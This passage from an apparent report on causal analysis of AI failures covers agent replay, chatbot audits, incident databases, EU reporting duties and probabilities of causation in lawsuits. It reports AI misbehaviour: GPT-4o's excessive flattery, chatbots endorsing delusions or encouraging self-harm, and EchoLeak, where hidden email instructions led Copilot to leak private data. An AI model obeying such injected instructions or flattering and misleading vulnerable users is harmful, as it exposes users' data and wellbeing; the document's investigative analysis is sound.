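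If an agent's later steps are random, a corrected run may also succeed by chance. Suppose a failed run has a 20% chance of succeeding each time someone reruns it without any correction. At least one of three attempts would then succeed 49% of the time, even if the corrections did nothing. An investigator needs to rerun the unchanged step as a control to find out how much of the repair rate is due to chance.

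### Graphs drawn by a language model

Replay can take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues compared CHIEF with FAMAS, a method that reruns each failed task many times and analyzes how the runs differ. On the hand-designed system, FAMAS used about 432,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per failure, while CHIEF used 55,000. When both had the correct answer to the task, FAMAS found the exact step more often in these long runs, 41% of the time against 29% for CHIEF. On the automatically designed systems, FAMAS found it 24% of the time, against 52% for CHIEF.

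CHIEF saves tokens by having a language model read the transcript once and draw a causal graph. The model divides the task into parts, links steps that appear to depend on one another, and writes down what each part should have achieved. It then works backwards from the failure. DeFA also relies on a graph drawn by a language model. Both methods ask the model whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, but neither reruns the task with the correction to check.

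Wang and colleagues warn that the model may invent links that can lead to a wrong diagnosis. In the film example, anyone can check that step 16 used the table from step 12. Whether a different table would have changed the answer is a causal question, and answering it requires changing the table and rerunning the later steps. The high accuracy of these methods doesn't show that their arrows are correct, because the benchmark scores only the final choice of agent and step. A graph could still save money by suggesting which few steps to replay.

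### When the same task sometimes succeeds

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for causes of failure without changing any runs. A benchmark had given 22 models 108 tasks, with three attempts at each. In 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others with identical inputs. Differences in model ability or task difficulty can't explain these mixed results.

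For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. Lee scored how closely each run matched the list by dividing the number of tools in both the run and the list by the number in either. The score was 0.06 higher in successful runs than in failed runs by the same model (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.08). An unlisted tool call also made the next call 23 percentage points more likely to be unlisted. Lee concludes that random drift away from the usual tools causes failure.

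The randomness of the runs supports a narrower conclusion, that the choice of the first tool made no detectable difference to success. All three attempts start from the same input, so that choice is effectively random. After that, the attempts have different histories, and an unusual tool may be a symptom of an earlier problem. An agent that misreads a date, for example, may try other tools because its searches keep failing. The misreading itself would not affect the measure, which records only the names of tools, not the agent's requests to them. An agent that gives up early will also never use the tools needed to finish the task, which lowers its match.

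Successful and failed runs did not differ significantly in the first half, and most of the difference appeared in the last quarter. Lee takes this as evidence against a single early mistake, but misreading a date early in the run could produce the same pattern.

Lee acknowledges that an unmeasured feature of a run could cause both the drift and the failure, and proposes a replay experiment to test this. Researchers would copy a run when it is three-quarters complete, let one copy continue, steer the other back to the usual tools, and compare how often each succeeds. Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs with the poorest match at that point would raise their success rate from 45% to 54%. This estimate is based on the observed association, so it could be too high if drift is mostly a symptom rather than a cause.

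### Replaying the chatbot but not the person

The same kind of replay can test how a chatbot responds to a vulnerable user. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania. A language model instructed to draw out unsafe replies played each user, and another rated the chatbot's behavior from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The ratings tended to rise as conversations went on.

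The researchers then chose conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 and replayed them from the first such reply, having the chatbot answer the preceding user message both as written and in a calmer version. Replaying the original message is an important control, because a reply chosen for its high score would probably score lower on a second draw even if the message stayed the same. The calmer message led to much less concerning replies, so the chatbot's behavior depended on what the user wrote.

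In a second experiment, they replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation. Over the following five turns, the difference averaged about 0.4 points on the 10-point scale and did not shrink significantly. Part of this difference may come from the rating model, which was also given the earlier conversation and could have rated the same later reply as more concerning after a harmful message than after a safe one.

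Neither experiment shows how the replies would affect a person. In the second one, the simulated user also answered the safer reply, but those answers came from a language model playing a distressed user. Another model can respond differently, and a patient is even more likely to. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played their customers, the AUC of a text-based failure detector fell from 0.81 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

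Replaying a real conversation can test how the user's message affects the model's reply, but not how the reply affects the user. An investigator can restore the transcript, change the user's message and generate the reply many times, but can't return a person to the same moment with no memory of the first reply.

The earlier study of delusional conversations estimated four pathways of influence. Replay could test the two that end in the chatbot's messages, including the chatbot's influence on itself, which was the strongest of the four. An investigator could remove the chatbot's earlier endorsements of a delusion, keep the user's messages unchanged, and see whether the chatbot still endorses the delusion later. Replay works best for small changes, because the user's messages may no longer make sense after the edited replies. It can't test the two pathways that end in the user's messages,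 which matter most for deciding whether the chatbot deepened the delusion.

Replay is more conclusive for the refund because the bad outcome is the agent's own action, so a rerun shows whether it recurs. When the bad outcome is something a person did or felt, reruns show only how likely the model was to give the reply that preceded it. If 98 of 100 reruns contain the same dangerous advice, the original was not a fluke. If the previous model version gives that advice just as often, the update did not make it more likely. Both tests require the original model, its full instructions and any stored memories of the user, which outside investigators often lack. Weilnhammer and colleagues, for example, tested the models through developer interfaces, without the safeguards and memory that a consumer app may add.

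## Incident reports and harm to individual users

Replay can show why a model behaved as it did, but only if someone noticed the failure and kept the log. When a chatbot may have harmed a user, outsiders usually have only a news story, a court filing or an entry in a public incident database. These reports show what can go wrong, but not how often, and many do not establish whether the AI system caused the harm.

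### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated." *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one. The database contains public allegations, and including one is not a ruling on whether it is true.

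To measure a chatbot's effect on harm, an analyst needs to know how many people came to harm and how many did not, among both users and non-users. An incident database contains only harmed users. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot and 3,000 of them come to harm. Even if every case reached the database, it would hold the same 3,000 records whether the risk without the chatbot was 0%, 2% or 3%. Editors therefore have to rely on the news story or filing to judge what would have happened without the chatbot.

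The database's inclusion rules are meant to leave out most uneventful use. A chatbot's wrong answer is not an incident if nobody relies on it. A dangerous action that the system's own safeguard stops usually isn't one either, so the database can't show which safeguards work. Atherton and McGregor also warn that English-language news, wealthy countries and prominent companies are probably overrepresented. When nobody knows when a harm occurred, editors may use the date of a lawsuit, which could make an old harm appear to follow a model update that had nothing to do with it.

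The OECD runs a monitor that finds AI incidents automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models therefore use journalists' accounts to classify whether an AI system led to harm. The monitor is also likely to count articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event, so coverage of a later lawsuit can raise the total without any new harm.

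Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw incident counts depend on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often use leads to harm. They tried to separate these factors for conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a reply as inadequate if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

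| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching records in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with inadequate replies | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with inadequate replies | 60% | 33% |

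The OECD monitor's records rose almost tenfold, while the estimated share of conversations with inadequate replies fell by nearly half. That fall is uncertain because Mengesha and colleagues took the quality of replies from OpenAI's tests of its own models on "challenging" conversations and applied the results to every chatbot and to ordinary conversations. Allowing for rough errors in their estimates, they found only a 59% probability that use rose while the rate of inadequate replies fell. These figures also don't show how many people chatbots harmed, because an inadequate reply doesn't necessarily cause harm.

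### Faults and vulnerability among reported cases

Selective reporting can also create false associations between the possible causes of an incident. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 cases involve a model fault, 10% involve a vulnerable user, and the two are independent. A case reaches the database if it involves at least one of the two.

| | Vulnerable user | Other user |
|---|---|---|
| Model fault | 100 | 900 |
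| No model fault | 900 | 8,100, none reported |

Among the reports, the model was at fault in 100 of the 1,000 cases with a vulnerable user, or 10%, and in all 900 of the others. In the full set of cases, faults are equally common for both groups. The association exists in the reports only because cases without a vulnerable user enter the database only when the model was at fault. Reporting is a collider here, as giving feedback was in the earlier example of two equally safe chatbots. An analyst who looked only at the reports might mistakenly conclude that harm comes either from a faulty model or from a vulnerable user, and that evidence of vulnerability suggests the model was not at fault.

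Real reporting is less clear-cut, and the false association can be positive or negative. The table uses the same 10,000 cases and varies only the chance that each kind reaches the database.

| Chance of a report with neither factor | With one factor | With both | Faults among reports on vulnerable users | Faults among other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 64% | 47% | 47% |
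| 1% | 5% | 90% | 67% | 36% |

In the middle row, a fault and a vulnerable user each multiply the chance of a report by eight, and the false association disappears. In the bottom row, cases with both get far more attention, perhaps because journalists find them more newsworthy. As a result, models appear in the database to fail vulnerable people more often. In all three rows, about half of the reports involve a fault, although only 10% of cases do.

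The reports alone can't show which row is closest to reality. A company could find out by checking a random sample of its conversations, reported or not, for faults and signs of vulnerability. Outside researchers rarely have access to such a sample.

### How databases and EU law word the causal link

The definition of an incident also affects which causal claims a set of reports can support.

| Definition or duty | Required link between the system and the harm |
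|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: incident | Without the system, the harm probably would not have happened in substantially the same way |
| OECD: incident | The system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm |
| OECD: hazard | The system's development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to" an incident |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | An incident or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" death or another listed serious harm |
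| EU AI Act: duty to report | The provider has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link" |
| EU AI Act: duty to report a death | The provider or deployer has established a causal relationship or suspects one |

The reporting duty in the European Commission's *Article 73* falls mainly on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have others develop them. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

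This threshold is low because nobody could run a trial or collect a person's medical history in 15 days. It suits an early warning system, in which a mistaken report leads only to an investigation. But some reports will concern harm that the AI system did not cause, so researchers can't treat every report as a confirmed case.

In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on the meaning of "directly or indirectly." DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that a system is a direct cause if the harm would not have occurred "but for" the system. A system is an indirect cause if the harm is a secondary effect. For example, it can misread a medical scan and lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. This example also passes the but-for test if the doctor would otherwise have treated the patient correctly. Direct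 and indirect causes differ in how many steps separate the system from the harm, and an indirect cause can matter just as much as a direct one.

The draft covers only harm from intended or reasonably foreseeable use. If a provider says that a user misused its system, the dispute may therefore depend on whether the provider should have expected that use.

Many chatbot cases may fall outside this duty. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that the guidance applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used for credit decisions. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice said the rules would apply from August 2026, but Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that an amendment published in July 2026 gave companies more time to meet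 some of the Act's obligations.

American rules on the most advanced models have a different purpose. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), California's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. New York has adopted the same definition. Neither law was written for cases such as a person's depression worsening during months of conversation with a chatbot.

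### The records an investigation needs

After reporting a serious incident under Article 73, a provider must investigate it. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first telling the authorities. According to Freshfields, examples in the draft guidance include modifying log files and replacing a component involved in the incident, so even a well-meant repair can destroy evidence.

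*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators should look for and which records they need. It borrows from aviation and other industries that treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes, which can run from an organization's practices to a single mistake.

| Type of cause | Example | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors, from design and development | Training on user feedback rewards flattery | Training documentation, records of changes, logs from the software around the model |
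| Contextual factors, from the task and surroundings | An email contains hidden malicious instructions | User prompts, outside material the agent read, tool permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors, in how the agent handles the task | The agent treats the hidden instructions as a request from its user | Written reasoning, replies and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in what an agent notices, concludes, decides or does, without claiming that the agent thinks like a person.

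They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the instructions and that Copilot encountered them through its access to the inbox. It doesn't show whether the model mistook the instructions for a request from the user, or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The model's written reasoning might help settle this, although it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

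A list of contributing factors is a set of hypotheses, and several can be true at once. If either a better filter or less access to email would have prevented a leak, both the weak filter and the broad access were but-for causes, and there is no single root cause. Factors can also act in combination. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes had caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial alone. Investigators who tested each change separately could have missed the combined effect.

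Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer when an incident needs investigation. They report that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. If a user's health declines over six months, the early conversations may have been deleted before anyone suspects the chatbot.

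People still need to report problems even when monitoring is automatic. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The records that Ezell and colleagues recommend can help explain an agent's behavior, but like other logs they contain little about the user's life outside the conversation.

### The probability of necessity

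Suppose investigators know that a person used a system and came to harm. The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that this person would have avoided the harm without the system:

PN = P(no harm without the system | used the system and came to harm).

This is the but-for test in the form of a probability. Let p₁ be the risk of harm with the system and p₀ the risk without it, and suppose nothing confounds the comparison. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed that these two risks limit PN to a range:

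max(0, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁).

If the risk is 3% with the system and 2% without it, the lower bound is (3 − 2) / 3, or one third. The upper bound is 1, because 98% / 3% is greater than 1. The probability that the system was necessary for a given user's harm is therefore between one third and 1.

The range is wide because the two risks don't show whether the same people would be harmed with and without the system. The table gives three possibilities for a population of 100,000.

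| Harmed either way | Harmed only with the system | Harmed only without it | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

In every row, 3,000 people come to harm if everyone uses the system and 2,000 if nobody does. In the top row, the system protects nobody, so 2,000 of the 3,000 harmed users would have come to harm anyway. In the bottom row, it protects 2,000 people and harms 3,000 different ones. A randomized trial of any size would show risks of 3% and 2% in all three cases, because researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the system.

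The upper bound matters only when harm is common. If the risk were 80% with the system and 60% without it, the system could have caused harm to at most 40% of people, because the other 60% would be harmed anyway. PN would then lie between 25% and 50%.

If the system never protects anyone, the probability of necessity (PN) equals its lower bound. Tian and Pearl point out that people who attribute harm to an exposure rarely state this assumption or the assumption of no confounding. The first assumption is doubtful for a chatbot, because the same service might comfort one person and isolate another.

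Confounding can make the lower bound too high. Suppose half of all people choose to use a chatbot, and 3% of users and 1% of non-users come to harm. An analyst who treats this gap as causal would put the lower bound at (3 − 1) / 3, or two thirds. But suppose a trial shows that 1.5% of the whole population would come to harm if nobody used the chatbot. Since the non-users' risk is 1%, the users' risk without it must be 2% to produce that average. The lower bound is then (3 − 2) / 3, or one third. Tian and Pearl's more general formulas combine observational data with a trial in this way.

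Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* that information about individuals can narrow the range. Suppose 20% of people have had a mental health crisis before. Each row in the table gives an overall risk of 3% with the chatbot and 2% without it.

| Effect of the chatbot | Earlier crisis: risk without → with | Others: risk without → with | PN after an earlier crisis | PN for others |
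|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much more harmful after a crisis | 4% → 11% | 1.5% → 1% | at least 64% | no useful lower bound |
| Adds one point to everyone's risk | 6% → 7% | 1% → 2% | at least 14% | at least 50% |

A user's earlier crisis strengthens the case that the chatbot caused the harm if the chatbot is especially dangerous to people with such a history, but weakens it if these people were already likely to come to harm and the chatbot adds the same small risk for everyone. Either situation could produce an average effect of one percentage point. A study that reported results separately for people with and without an earlier crisis could distinguish between them.

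Harm also varies in severity. A user might have become mildly depressed without a chatbot but severely depressed with it. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the bounds to ordered outcomes, so an analyst can bound the probability that the harm would have been milder without the chatbot.

### When a doubled risk is enough

Civil courts commonly ask whether a causal claim is more likely true than not. If the risk ratio is RR = p₁ / p₀, the lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN) is 1 − 1/RR, which is 50% at a risk ratio of 2 and higher above that. An unconfounded study showing that a system more than doubles the risk therefore supports the claim that it probably caused a given user's harm, if that user resembles the people in the study. The bound holds even if the system protects some users, because any protection would only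 raise PN.

A system can probably have caused a harm even when the risk ratio is below 2. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites Greenland (1999) and Dawid and colleagues (2014) for this point and illustrates it with an example. In one group, exposure raises the risk of harm from 10% to 40%. In another, it lowers the risk from 80% to 10%. If the two groups are the same size, exposure reduces the overall risk from 45% to 25%. But four-fifths of the exposed people who come to harm are in the first group, and at least three-quarters of those would have avoided harm without exposure. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, although the risk ratio is only 0.56.

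Risk ratios can also hide effects on timing. Suppose that without a chatbot, 2,000 people would have a breakdown in the tenth month of a year. With the chatbot, they have it in the second month, and another 1,000 people have a breakdown they would otherwise have avoided. Counting breakdowns over the year gives 3,000 instead of 2,000, a risk ratio of 1.5. But the chatbot harmed all 3,000 people, because the first 2,000 lost eight months of better health. Whether a court should count an earlier breakdown as harm is a legal question that can't be answered from the yearly risk ratio.

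Small errors matter because of the 50% threshold. If a study estimates a risk ratio of 2.1, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.4, the lower bound on PN is 52%, but the interval for that bound runs from 23% to 71%. Confounding can also push the estimated bound across 50%, and adjustment may not remove the error, as the Facebook advertising experiments showed.

A strict rule also has uneven results. Suppose a system never protects anyone from harm, and 1,000 people would be harmed without it. With a risk ratio of 1.9, 1,900 people are harmed, 900 of them because of the system, but none can recover damages on the statistics alone. With a risk ratio of 2.1, 2,100 people are harmed, 1,100 of them because of the system, and all 2,100 can recover. A court could avoid this by awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation, but part of the damages would then go to people whom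 the system did not harm.

### What population data can show in a lawsuit

Mengesha and colleagues describe news reports from 2024 to 2026 about people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. Families then sued for wrongful death, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. A settlement does not by itself show whether a chatbot caused a death. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors still describe wrongdoing as alleged if the settlement includes no admission of it.

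The causal arguments in such a suit depend on what the chatbot is compared with. Suppose the risk of serious harm is 3% without any chatbot, 3% with a chatbot that lacks a safeguard, and 2% with the same chatbot and the safeguard. The company can truthfully say that its chatbot did not raise the rate of harm compared with having no chatbot. But a family that blames the missing safeguard is comparing 3% with 2%, which implies a probability of at least one third that the safeguard would have prevented the harm. Evidence about companionship chatbots in general may therefore be of little use in judging a claim that a particular warning or intervention was missing.

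Population data can help both sides. A family could use an experiment to show that a design raises the risk of harm, or test results to show that a safer design was possible. Using OpenAI's figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's replies were inadequate in about 60% of relevant conversations until July 2025 and in 8% by the last three months of that year. The drop suggests that large improvements were possible, but not that the company could have made them earlier or that a better reply would have prevented a particular death.

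Some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. Deaths in so large a group don't by themselves show whether the chatbot caused any of them.

To argue that a chatbot caused a particular death, a family needs the transcript. It can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised the subject of suicide, whether the replies encouraged the user or urged them to get help, and whether the user described changing a plan because of a reply. Replaying the conversation can show how likely the model was to give the same reply again. But, as in the earlier study of delusional conversations, neither the transcript nor the replay shows what the user would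 have done after a different reply.

The company could reply that the person was already at risk and turned to the chatbot because of it, which would be user selection in a single case. Medical records, earlier messages to friends and relatives' accounts can show whether the person had made plans before using the chatbot or had just suffered a loss. The family could answer that this history made the chatbot more dangerous to the person. Either side could be right, as the example of people with an earlier crisis showed, so the history is most useful alongside a study of how the chatbot affects people with similar histories.

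| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot raises the rate of harm | A trial or a well-designed natural experiment |
| A missing safeguard raises the rate of harm | A comparison of versions with and without the safeguard |
| This model was likely to give the dangerous reply | Replays with the original model, instructions and conversation |
| The reply influenced this person | The transcript, and what the person said or did afterwards |
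| The harm would have happened anyway | The person's history and other events at the time, together with risks for similar people |

The but-for test can fail when there are several causes. Suppose a user receives equally dangerous encouragement from a chatbot and an online forum, and either would have been enough to cause the harm. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the harm, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, address this problem in groups of AI agents. Their method is related to a legal test under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. By that test, the chatbot and the forum are both causes, and Du and Chen's measure would give each a degree of responsibility of one half.

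Their method checks each proposed cause by removing it and running the agents again. Its full guarantees hold only if the components repeat their behavior exactly and there is a record of every influence between agents. Neither condition holds for a person's life, so a court has to infer from incomplete evidence what would have happened otherwise.

Du and Chen also follow negligence law and separate four findings: whether someone had a duty, whether they breached it, whether the breach caused the outcome, and what harm resulted. A court could therefore find that a company should have installed a safeguard, but that the person would have died even with the safeguard in place.
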